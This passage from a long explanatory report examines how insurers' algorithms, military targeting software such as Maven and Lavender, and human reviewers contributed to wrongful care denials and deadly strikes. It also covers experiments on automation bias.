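| Long-term acute care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% | 64% |

The reversal rates on appeal range from 36% to 95%, but insurers reversed a similar share of all denials for each type. If a reversal means the denial was wrong, the true error rate for nursing facility denials could be anywhere from 17%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 99%, if every one was wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the rate towards the lower end. But the sickest patients, and those without a determined relative, may be the least able to appeal. When UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for the care of Dolores Millam,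 who could not put weight on her broken leg, her daughter says she made about 100 phone calls.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the denial was wrong, because the appeal may include records that were missing from the first request. KFF suggests another reason for reversals. An insurer that upholds its own denial has to send the case to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. The insurer may be better off approving care for the few who appeal. HHS OIG's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that reversal rates for rehabilitation facilities ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another, a gap that is hard to explain by differences in medical error alone.

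UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's). Either nearly all of those denials were wrong, or the company reverses almost any denial that is appealed, even when the denial was right, in which case a member's care depends on whether she appeals.

In 2022 the inspector general audited a random sample of 250 requests that 15 large insurers had denied in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Physicians and coding experts found that 13% had met Medicare's rules. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) gives the inspector general's estimate that, at the same rate, insurers would have wrongly denied 84,812 requests in 2019. With 250 cases, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The sample covered all kinds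 of care, so the rate for nursing homes may differ.

Insurers can reverse 90% of appealed denials even if only 13% of all denials are wrong. Suppose 130 of 1,000 denials are wrong and 100 patients appeal, 90 of whom were wrongly denied. If insurers reverse those 90 denials, the reversal rate is 90%. The other 40 wrongly denied patients will go without care or pay for it themselves.

Patients whose coverage ends during a stay can use a faster appeal to an outside contractor. Those appeals more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, from about 96,000 to more than 227,000, partly because more people had joined Medicare Advantage. But a patient who wins may get only a few more days of coverage. Gloria Bent won two appeals for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery. Another denial came days after the second appeal, and she lost the third. Her husband went home with a fever and was in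 hospital the next day with what proved to be bacterial meningitis. A former case manager told Ross and Herman that supervisors had her request new records as soon as a patient won, so the review could start again. naviHealth says repeated denials can have good reasons, such as when a wheelchair ramp that a patient needed to go home has been installed.

In July 2026 two senators asked Humana, another large insurer, how many members who won such an appeal then received another termination notice, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. The answer would show whether Bent's experience was common.

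UnitedHealthcare staff had also discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. They said the aim was to make the correct decision earlier, which would help those patients. But if an insurer corrects only the mistakes that patients would have appealed, its reversal rate will fall while everyone else's denials stand.

### How much was the algorithm?

The Senate subcommittee obtained denial rates and more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers that together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. Its October 2024 report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after hospital rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, while its rate for all requests barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%. By type of facility, the rates were:

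| Insurer | Skilled nursing, 2019 → 2022 | Rehabilitation, 2019 → 2022 | Long-term acute care, 2019 → 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% → 12.6% | 43.6% → 71.4% | 53.7% → 83.7% |
| Humana | 7.1% → 6.3% | 55.4% → 51.3% | 57.3% → 61.4% |
| CVS | 18.8% → 19.7% | 39.3% → 48.1% | 61.7% → 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022, and its denials rose from about 3,000 to 34,000. The table is only weak evidence that nH Predict caused this. A naviHealth witness swore in the Lokken case that the company does not use the program for rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, yet UnitedHealthcare's denial rates for these rose by 28 and 30 percentage points. Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017, and its denial rate for nursing facilities was lower in 2022 than in 2019. CVS had the highest rate for nursing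 facilities throughout.

Management decisions may explain more of the denials than the software does. CVS calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for inpatient care. It later shelved a plan to require fewer advance approvals because the change would have lost too much of those savings. A company can reduce nursing-home stays with an algorithm, a training course or a strict form. The algorithm may make the work faster and the denials easier to defend, because a predicted date looks more like a medical finding than a budget does.

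All three insurers told the subcommittee that their automated systems could only approve requests, and that a human reviewer had to make any denial. This requirement prevents a computer error from denying care by itself, but the software can still influence reviewers' decisions. When UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff, reviews got faster and the denial rate rose. The company attributed the increase to reviewers finding evidence they had previously missed. That may be true, but reviewers might also have looked harder for reasons to refuse requests that the model had not approved. The subcommittee did not have the case files needed to determine which explanation was correct.

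Insurers also have a reasonable case for limiting these stays. Nursing homes have long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, most people would rather be at home, and a longer stay carries a risk of infection. The subcommittee's report cites studies, mostly with data from 2018 or earlier, in which Medicare Advantage patients used less care after leaving the hospital and did as well as other patients or better. So a shorter average stay is not evidence of harm, but patients who need a longer stay than average are harmed when they can't get one.

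### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna used a much simpler process, called PxDx. Software picked out claims in which the test or treatment did not match a diagnosis on Cigna's list, and doctors signed the denials in batches. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the company's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours.

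Cigna replied that PxDx only matches codes and involves no artificial intelligence. It said the system dealt mostly with inexpensive tests and treatments, and that patients had already received them, so nobody went without care. These differences from nH Predict are important because a surprise bill for a blood test is usually less serious than losing a nursing-home bed, and easier to reverse.

But the reply doesn't explain why doctors were involved. No doctor is needed to check whether a claim's code is on a list, because a computer can do that. And 1.2 seconds is not long enough for a doctor to open the file, let alone judge whether the patient had a good reason for the test. A law that covered only artificial intelligence would also fail to address this problem.

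### Does a doctor's signature help?

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances. Medicare told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but that they cannot end care based on the prediction alone and that a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, likewise requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make decisions about medical necessity. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so it is broad enough to apply to a system like PxDx. But SB 1120 offers little help to patients like Walter, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage.

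Requiring a doctor's signature probably changed little by itself, because the insurers say doctors were already signing their denials. The federal rule goes further by requiring an individual assessment, but Medicare's February 2024 guidance did not explain how a company should keep a predicted date from influencing the person making that assessment. Denials did not obviously become rarer. Humana refused 6.3% of requests for nursing facilities in 2022 and 13.5% in June 2024. One month at one insurer is weak evidence, and the rules might have prevented an even larger rise.

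Sending a case to a doctor can make a denial more likely. Until November 2023, naviHealth's nurses and therapists could not approve skilled nursing care for most nursing-home residents and had to pass these requests to a physician. Two current and former employees told Ross and Herman that the physicians nearly always refused. naviHealth disputed this and said the cases were complex enough to need a doctor. In November 2023, it began letting its frontline staff approve more of them. In June 2024, insurers and their contractors still refused 40% of requests from nursing-home residents, compared with 11% from everyone else. HHS OIG recommended that Medicare find out why the rates differed.

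A doctor with the same file, the same few minutes and the same employer will probably make much the same decisions. Changing the conditions of the review would help more. An insurer could hide the predicted date until the doctor has recorded a judgment, drop the length-of-stay targets, and keep paying until someone has examined the patient and written down what has improved. These changes would cost money, and some patients would stay longer than they need to. A randomised trial could test whether the changes are worth it.

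In January 2026, Medicare started WISeR, a pilot in six states that uses AI tools to help decide requests for advance approval in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required such approval. The pilot covers a limited set of services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators, and only a clinician can refuse a request. But Medicare pays the companies that run the reviews a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse doubtful requests. Medicare could check whether they refuse too many by repeating the inspector general's 2022 audit on the pilot's refusals.

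## Minab and Gaza: Target Recommendations That Led to Strikes

A check on a military target list can protect the people inside a listed building only if it happens before the strike. A nursing-home patient whose coverage ends too early can appeal, but these people do not know the building is on the list, and correcting the error later does not help anyone the strike has killed.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military had used a program called the Maven Smart System to help draw up that day's targets. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers described another program, Lavender, which scored people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants. Neither military has published its records, so most of what the public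 knows about the software's role comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

### The steps of a deliberate strike

A military plans a "deliberate" strike in advance, unlike a strike on someone who is already shooting. In the US system, an analyst first nominates a target, such as a building, with a file that gives its location, its function and the reason for hitting it. Other analysts then verify that the building is what the file describes. If they find that it is a school, they should take it off the list, according to Newser, and should recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

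Lawyers consider whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Specialists in civilian harm estimate who else is nearby, and may suggest a smaller weapon, a different hour or no strike. A commander then approves or rejects the target. After approval, a crew launches a weapon at a set of coordinates, and may know as little about the evidence as the marshals who arrested Angela Lipps.

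The early steps can take years, since buildings don't move. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, kept a list of possible targets in Iran long before the war. A file that was right when an analyst wrote it can therefore be wrong by the time a commander uses it.

Maven mainly affects nomination and verification. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes its two main parts: computer-vision algorithms that search drone and satellite images for objects such as vehicles, and the Maven Smart System, which combines the results with radar, written intelligence and other data to help staff choose targets. Google was the Pentagon's first partner on the project but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir replaced it. People still carry out the later steps, but Maven influences how many files reach the lawyers and the commander, and how quickly.

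The military also used Maven with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, while The New York Times (2026) reports that it helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The two accounts may differ partly in wording, because a point of interest that staff usually accept is in practice a suggested target.

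### The school beside the base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been inside the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a wall separating the two first appears between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) dated the school's separate entrances to 2015 or early 2016 and found an outdoor play area on Google Earth images from 2017. The title of Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* indicates that the school also had a website. An analyst could have identified the building as a school from information available online.

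Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, was in the schoolyard with her preschool class at about 11:16 a.m. when the first missile hit the school steps. A second missile hit the building less than a minute later. The school had just told families it was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived. Airwars (2026), a non-profit that investigates civilian casualties, compiled these accounts from Iranian and international media.

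US responsibility is about as well established as it can be without a formal admission. Joseph Dempsey, a military analyst in London, identified the missile as a type of Tomahawk, though he did not rule out a previously unknown model. Neither Israel nor Iran has similar missiles. An official told NPR that the military's preliminary assessment was that the US was at fault. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

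The published death tolls differ slightly:

| Source | Dead at the school | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, early reports | 168 | Most, or all, depending on the report |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission, September 2026 | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 |

The prosecutor's count, which includes a six-month fetus, replaced the earlier 168. Iranian authorities could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies, so some correction was likely. Airwars has named all 157 victims in its count. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives the UN mission's combined total for two strikes as at least 178. Of those people, 22 died in the city of Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for Minab. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

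The UN mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". That would rule out a stray missile aimed at the base next door, but it does not mean that anyone set out to kill children, because everyone involved could have believed that the building was military.

The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed a war crime, but news reports differ on which one. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (AP and Yeung, 2026) describes it as launching indiscriminate attacks, while *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes the offence as "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The investigators also thought that US forces had acted recklessly (Reuters, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026).

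Reasonable grounds is a much lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. Iran did not let the mission in, and the US did not answer its requests for information. A State Department official told CNN that the Trump administration rejects the report as not credible. Investigators can judge from satellite images and video which building the missiles hit, but they need American records to show who knew what beforehand. The mission's finding about the point of impact is therefore stronger than its finding of recklessness.

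### What officials say went wrong

The fullest account of the American side comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the review's findings in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. The headline overstates the findings, which list outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes.

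US databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility. According to The New York Times, one reason nobody had updated the entry was that the Defense Intelligence Agency had long focused more on Iran's missiles than on its navy. One analyst did notice in 2019 that the site had changed, and recorded this in a digital tool. But the tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the correction never reached the people choosing targets. This differs from ordinary uncertainty absorption because the analyst did write the doubt down.

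Since 2023 the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has required commanders to presume that a building is civilian unless their information indicates otherwise. At Minab, the database indicated that the school was not civilian, so the presumption did not protect it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument is persuasive because the missing information was free and public, though a commander would reply that someone had to look for such information at hundreds of other sites too.

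No specialist in civilian harm assessed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts that reduced the number of these specialists across the Pentagon by about 90%, and Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. At an hour per target, one person would need 25 working weeks to check 1,000 targets, while ten people would need two and a half. Central Command had kept its target list for years, so the original team of ten would have had time to check most of it before the war. They would have had less time for the hundreds of locations that planners reportedly added in the last few weeks, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

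Several news organisations with their own sources agree that the intelligence was out of date, and the satellite images support this. The other causes are less certain. An officer who relied on the target list has a reason to blame the intelligence, and an official who opposed the staff cuts has a reason to emphasise them. Nobody can know whether a civilian-harm specialist would have caught the mistake. A specialist would probably have seen a playground in a recent satellite image, but might have checked only the official database, which listed the site as an IRGC facility.

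### How much did Maven contribute?

Bloomberg's sources said that the school was among the sites Maven recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign instead blame the human analysts who missed the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school, an error that Semafor says AI would be unlikely to make.

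These accounts disagree more about blame than about events. Analysts left a false entry in the database, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and people approved the recommendation. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) notes that public debate has centred on the narrow question of whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target. The reporting so far points to an old database entry rather than a misread image.

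Planners might have chosen to strike the site even without Maven, because it had been in the database as a military facility for years. But Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With slower methods, they would probably have had a shorter list for that day or started later. Whether the school would have been on the shorter list depends on its priority, which is not public.

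According to Bloomberg, some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on a check that nobody had built. Taking the lack of an alert as a sign that the intelligence was sound would be automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn have studied automation bias in a survey experiment on national security decisions, but nobody has published a measurement of it among Central Command's staff.

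CNN's sources described almost the opposite failure. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports their claim that the platform used to develop targets did contain repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that the military ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one program and staff expected them in another. Better software would help if no warning appeared, but if commanders saw the warnings and went ahead, adding more will do little good unless a strike cannot proceed until someone has addressed them.

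David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October 2026 that he believed a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise. That doesn't show how much AI contributed, because a person can make the final decision while relying almost completely on the AI's recommendation.

### Central Command's new checks

Central Command has since tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets and, with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, made dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added public information to the process.

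Using more AI to address overreliance on AI makes sense for this particular error. A program that compared the database entry with recent images and with Iranian business listings, where the school also appeared, would have had a good chance of detecting the conflict. It could check every target on a list of thousands, which a handful of specialists cannot do. The public information is especially important because a checker that uses only the official database will repeat the database's mistakes, just as Michigan's investigators repeated the computer's mistake when they also averaged people's wages.

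Whether the new software reduces mistakes depends on how many it flags and whether analysts keep checking the other targets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a list of 1,000 targets contains 10 mistakes, and analysts working alone catch 5 of them. The software flags 8 of the 10, along with about 50 correct targets. If the analysts resolve every flag correctly and check the other targets as carefully as before, about 1 mistake gets through on average. If they check only the flagged targets, 2 get through, which is still fewer than 5. But if the software flags only 3 of the 10 mistakes and the analysts check only the flagged targets, 7 get through, 2 more than without the software.

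The catch rate matters a great deal, but neither Palantir nor the military has published it. Central Command could measure it by adding known schools and clinics, mislabelled as military sites, to a practice target list and counting how many are caught.

Maven can flag a target but cannot correct the military's official databases, so an analyst still has to get the entry changed, and that step failed after 2019. If a flag takes a target off the list until someone clears it, an overworked staff will strike too few targets, but if the flag is only a message on a screen, the same staff may strike a school. Given the stakes, taking the target off the list by default is much better for a building that will still be there next week, though it is harder to defend for a missile launcher that is about to fire.

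Central Command was also slow to find out what had happened. After a strike, analysts first assess whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. By that measure, the Minab strike succeeded. After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always goes on to review all the available information, but as of early July nobody had ordered that review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises CNN's reporting. One source told CNN that the review could not run alongside the independent investigation that began in March. That is a reasonable explanation for keeping the inquiries separate, but other sources said that Central Command had also restricted access to interviews with the people involved, while commanders who could have used them were still launching strikes.

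The independent investigators submitted their findings in April. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. As of late October, the Pentagon had not announced a publication date.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The error at Minab was an outdated label on a building. Lavender reportedly began with a score for each person, so it resembles the Dutch and American fraud models more closely than the Minab case does.

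The journalist Yuval Abraham described the Lavender system in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. Staff had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it rated other people from 1 to 100 by how many features they shared with those members. The features could include changing phones or addresses often, which civilians in a war also do, or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

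Officers had to choose the score above which a person was treated as a militant, because the scores themselves have no natural cutoff. One source said the number of names on the list depended on this threshold. At its peak, the list had about 37,000 names. A source said that when the army defined Hamas membership broadly, the system also picked out police and civil defence workers.

Early in the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was correct about 90% of the time. The army then approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. If that rate held for all 37,000 people listed, about 3,700 of them were not militants.

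Unlike the figures from tests of face recognition programs, this one is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, but it applies only to the threshold at which the staff took the sample. Suppose 4% of the 20,000 highest-scoring names are errors, or 800 people, and 10% of the full list of 37,000 are, or 3,700. Then 2,900 of the last 17,000 names are wrong, which is 17%. Someone near the bottom of the list is much more likely to have been wrongly flagged than the average person on it, and an officer who sees only a name cannot tell where on the list it came from. The staff who checked the sample may also have used some of the same intelligence as the machine, in which case the true error rate could be higher.

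One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. Hamas has no women in its fighting ranks, so a woman's name had to be an error. At that rate, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The check catches an error only when the person wrongly flagged is a woman. If 100 of 1,000 names are errors and 30 of those are women, the reviewer rejects the 30 and approves 70 men who are not militants. The sources mentioned men who shared a name or nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Twenty seconds is not enough time to find out who has a phone now. One source said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", which was true when the person wrongly flagged was a man.

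The officers also said that the army often bombed these men at home at night because they were easier to find there, using another system that signalled when they had arrived. In the first weeks of the war, they said, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Under the rule for deciding how sure is sure enough, a 90% probability justifies a strike only if killing the wrong man is at most nine times as bad as sparing a low-ranking militant. That ratio is already disturbing, and it doesn't count the family. If the man isn't a militant, everyone in the house dies for no military gain. Even a strike on a correctly identified militant may kill many more civilians than militants.

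The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. It also said it assesses each strike individually and does not carry out strikes when the expected civilian harm is excessive.

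The two accounts are partly compatible. A database that cross-references sources could feed a program that ranks people, and officers under pressure could ignore a rule requiring independent examination. The Guardian also found a recorded 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find people who resembled known militants. The lecture supports the claim that Israel had such a tool, though the officer was talking about an earlier campaign and said that people made the decisions. The claims about the 90%, the 20 seconds and the civilian limits still depend on the six sources, who may have seen only part of the operation, and nobody outside the military has been able to check those claims against its records.

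### Can AI reduce civilian harm?

People make terrible targeting mistakes without any AI, so AI should be compared with tired analysts working from old files. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, an American defence research organisation, argued in 2022 that AI could help by detecting civilians who have entered an area, or by flagging changes at a site since the last estimate of likely harm. Flagging such changes would have been useful at Minab. AI could also do routine work faster, giving people more time for difficult cases.

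The commander decides whether the people who verify targets get time to do so. According to Bloomberg, Maven saved hours of work at Minab, and the military used the time to hit more targets. An army could instead hit the same number of targets and spend the saved hours on verification, but it has strong reasons not to in the first days of a war.

There is little evidence that AI has reduced civilian harm. In an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, Shabibi examined one of Maven's first uses, in Somalia. The US military introduced Maven there in December 2017, at an airbase used by special forces, after training its algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

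The analysis can't show that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used the software, so outside researchers can compare harm before and after its arrival but not between strikes with and without it. At about the same time, in March 2017, President Trump had also relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes grew. If strikes triple and civilian deaths double, each strike kills a third fewer civilians on average. But if Maven helped the military find enough targets to triple its strikes, the extra deaths would be partly an effect of the software. Counts of civilian deaths in Somalia are also uncertain because reporters could not safely visit many of the places where strikes happened.

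Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in which the software's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Even if Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to find out who was in it, and the commander had very little time to do so.

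The Pentagon could publish the number of civilians killed per strike with Maven and without it, but comparing the two figures could mislead because commanders may use the software more in crowded areas or in the busiest weeks of a war. A better test would take old target files whose errors are now known, such as the Minab file, and compare how many errors one group of analysts catches with the software and another catches without it.

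## Experiments on Whether People Catch Machine Errors

Nobody outside the military can count how many bad targets its analysts catch, but psychologists have tested since the 1990s whether people catch machine errors in other tasks. They give participants a machine's advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how often they notice the errors. Most of the results are discouraging for anyone who relies on human review. But in some experiments people deferred to a machine no more than to a human adviser, and in others they would have made fewer mistakes by trusting the machine more.

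### Silence and bad advice on a simulated flight

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a flight-simulation experiment. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated it as a warning about cockpit design. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, eighty students each completed eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a point on the map.

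Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

A person who misses something because the machine missed it makes an error of omission. A person who follows a machine's wrong advice, despite evidence against it, makes an error of commission. The students made many errors of both kinds:

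| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 where the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the silent events as 65%, but their average of 2.44 misses implies 59%, and only the 59% figure fits their total score. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

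The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. Students made fewer errors if they thought it gave bad advice more often, and more errors if they felt that it had taken over responsibility for the task.

Even so, the aid raised the average score by five points, because it was usually right. People gave about 13 more correct responses for every 100 events the aid handled properly, and about 52 fewer for every 100 it got wrong. At those rates, it would stop raising the average score if about one in five of its outputs were wrong. But this calculation counts all mistakes equally. If following a wrong instruction means jailing an innocent person, an aid can improve the average score and still do more harm than good.

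### Not looking, or looking and deferring

The flight experiment does not show whether students ignored the gauges (the weak form of automation bias) or read them and followed the aid anyway (the strong form). Jovchevski and colleagues cite experiments that come closer to separating the two.

The evidence cited for the weak form is a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In simple cases, students made 65.8% more errors of commission when the computer gave wrong advice than when it gave none, partly because they looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

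The evidence for the strong form comes from people who had already formed their own judgment. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without an AI system's help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect was larger in a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024. Among players who had judged that a partner was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice supposedly from an AI system told them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

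Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that such deference may be rational, since an unsure expert who has had good experience with the system might be right to follow it. They reply that what matters is whether people rely on the system more than its real performance justifies, however unsure they feel. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant is creditworthy and knows that the scoring system had data on few applicants with irregular incomes, but follows its high-risk label anyway. Their reply is convincing for the loan officer, who has a specific reason to doubt this score, but less so for the pathologists, who may have had no such reason and whose 38 bad changes could be identified only afterwards.

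An institution that wants the most accurate decisions may be happy with a reviewer who always agrees with a good machine, but it can't then claim that the reviewer protects anyone from the machine's errors.

Both forms of automation bias require that the reviewer had a realistic chance to use the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore call the reported 20-second checks of Lavender's targets wrongful use or misuse of the system, not automation bias. This description puts more of the blame on whoever set the pace.

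### Finding a face on a list

Reviewing face matches is harder than the students' task with the gauges, because no instrument on the screen shows the right answer. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of eight candidates that a Cognitec program had picked from more than a million Australian passport photographs. Half the lists included an older picture of the person being searched for. Participants had 18 seconds to choose a face or decide the person was not there.

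Untrained participants were right on 47.6% of the lists, and passport officers who used such software in their daily work were right on 48.1%. The person was missing from half of the lists, so answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%.

Seven specialist examiners did much better, at 69.1%. They chose the wrong face less often, but missed the right one about as often as everyone else. White and colleagues blame some of the difficulty on the lookalikes that such a large search turns up. The photographs were also often taken years apart, but they were passport pictures, which are usually much clearer than footage from a shop camera.

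The participants did not know which candidate the program preferred. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) studied what happens when people do know. Volunteers saw twelve pairs of faces, some with a label saying that a computer or another person had judged the pair to be the "same person" or "different people". For each pair, half of the volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so the labels contained no useful information.

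When two photographs showed different people, volunteers wrongly called them a match 25% of the time after a "same" label, 17% after a "different" label and 19% with no label. When the photographs showed the same person, volunteers correctly called them a match 72% of the time after a "same" label and 66% after a "different" label. Because the labels shifted correct and false matches in the same direction, overall accuracy hardly changed.

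Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to analyze the labels' effect. The theory distinguishes between how well people can tell whether two faces match and how alike the faces must look before people say "same". The labels changed only the second. In effect, each volunteer had a threshold, like the one in the software, and a "same" label lowered it. Telling reviewers to look more carefully may therefore do little good. A detective who compares two photographs after a program has suggested a match, as in Fargo, is likely to apply a lower standard than someone who has not seen the result.

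A more recent experiment had a less consistent result. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 online participants to compare a picture of a robber with three candidates, all presumably innocent, and randomly gave the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the face with a score of 98 as one point more like the robber than the face with 84. But the scores did not affect whom they accused. Of the 110 people who picked someone, about a third chose each candidate.

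Background information seemed to have a stronger effect. In another search, participants who made a choice picked the candidate with similar past convictions 51% of the time, and the other two 26% and 23% of the time. The two searches used different faces, so the experiment can't show that a criminal record is more persuasive than a score. Most participants also failed the attention check. It may be more worrying that 74% of participants picked an innocent man in the search with scores, although "none of them" was an option.

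### When the machine is better than its reviewer

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people judge each pair of faces, then showed them a simulated system's answer and let them change their own. They truthfully told participants that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing the system's answers raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done much better by always copying the system.

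In the published counts, participants switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times and from a right answer to the system's wrong one 138 times, gaining about eleven correct answers for each one lost. But they were not very good at telling when the system was right. By a rough calculation, when they disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer about half the time if it was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong. They caught only about a quarter of its errors.

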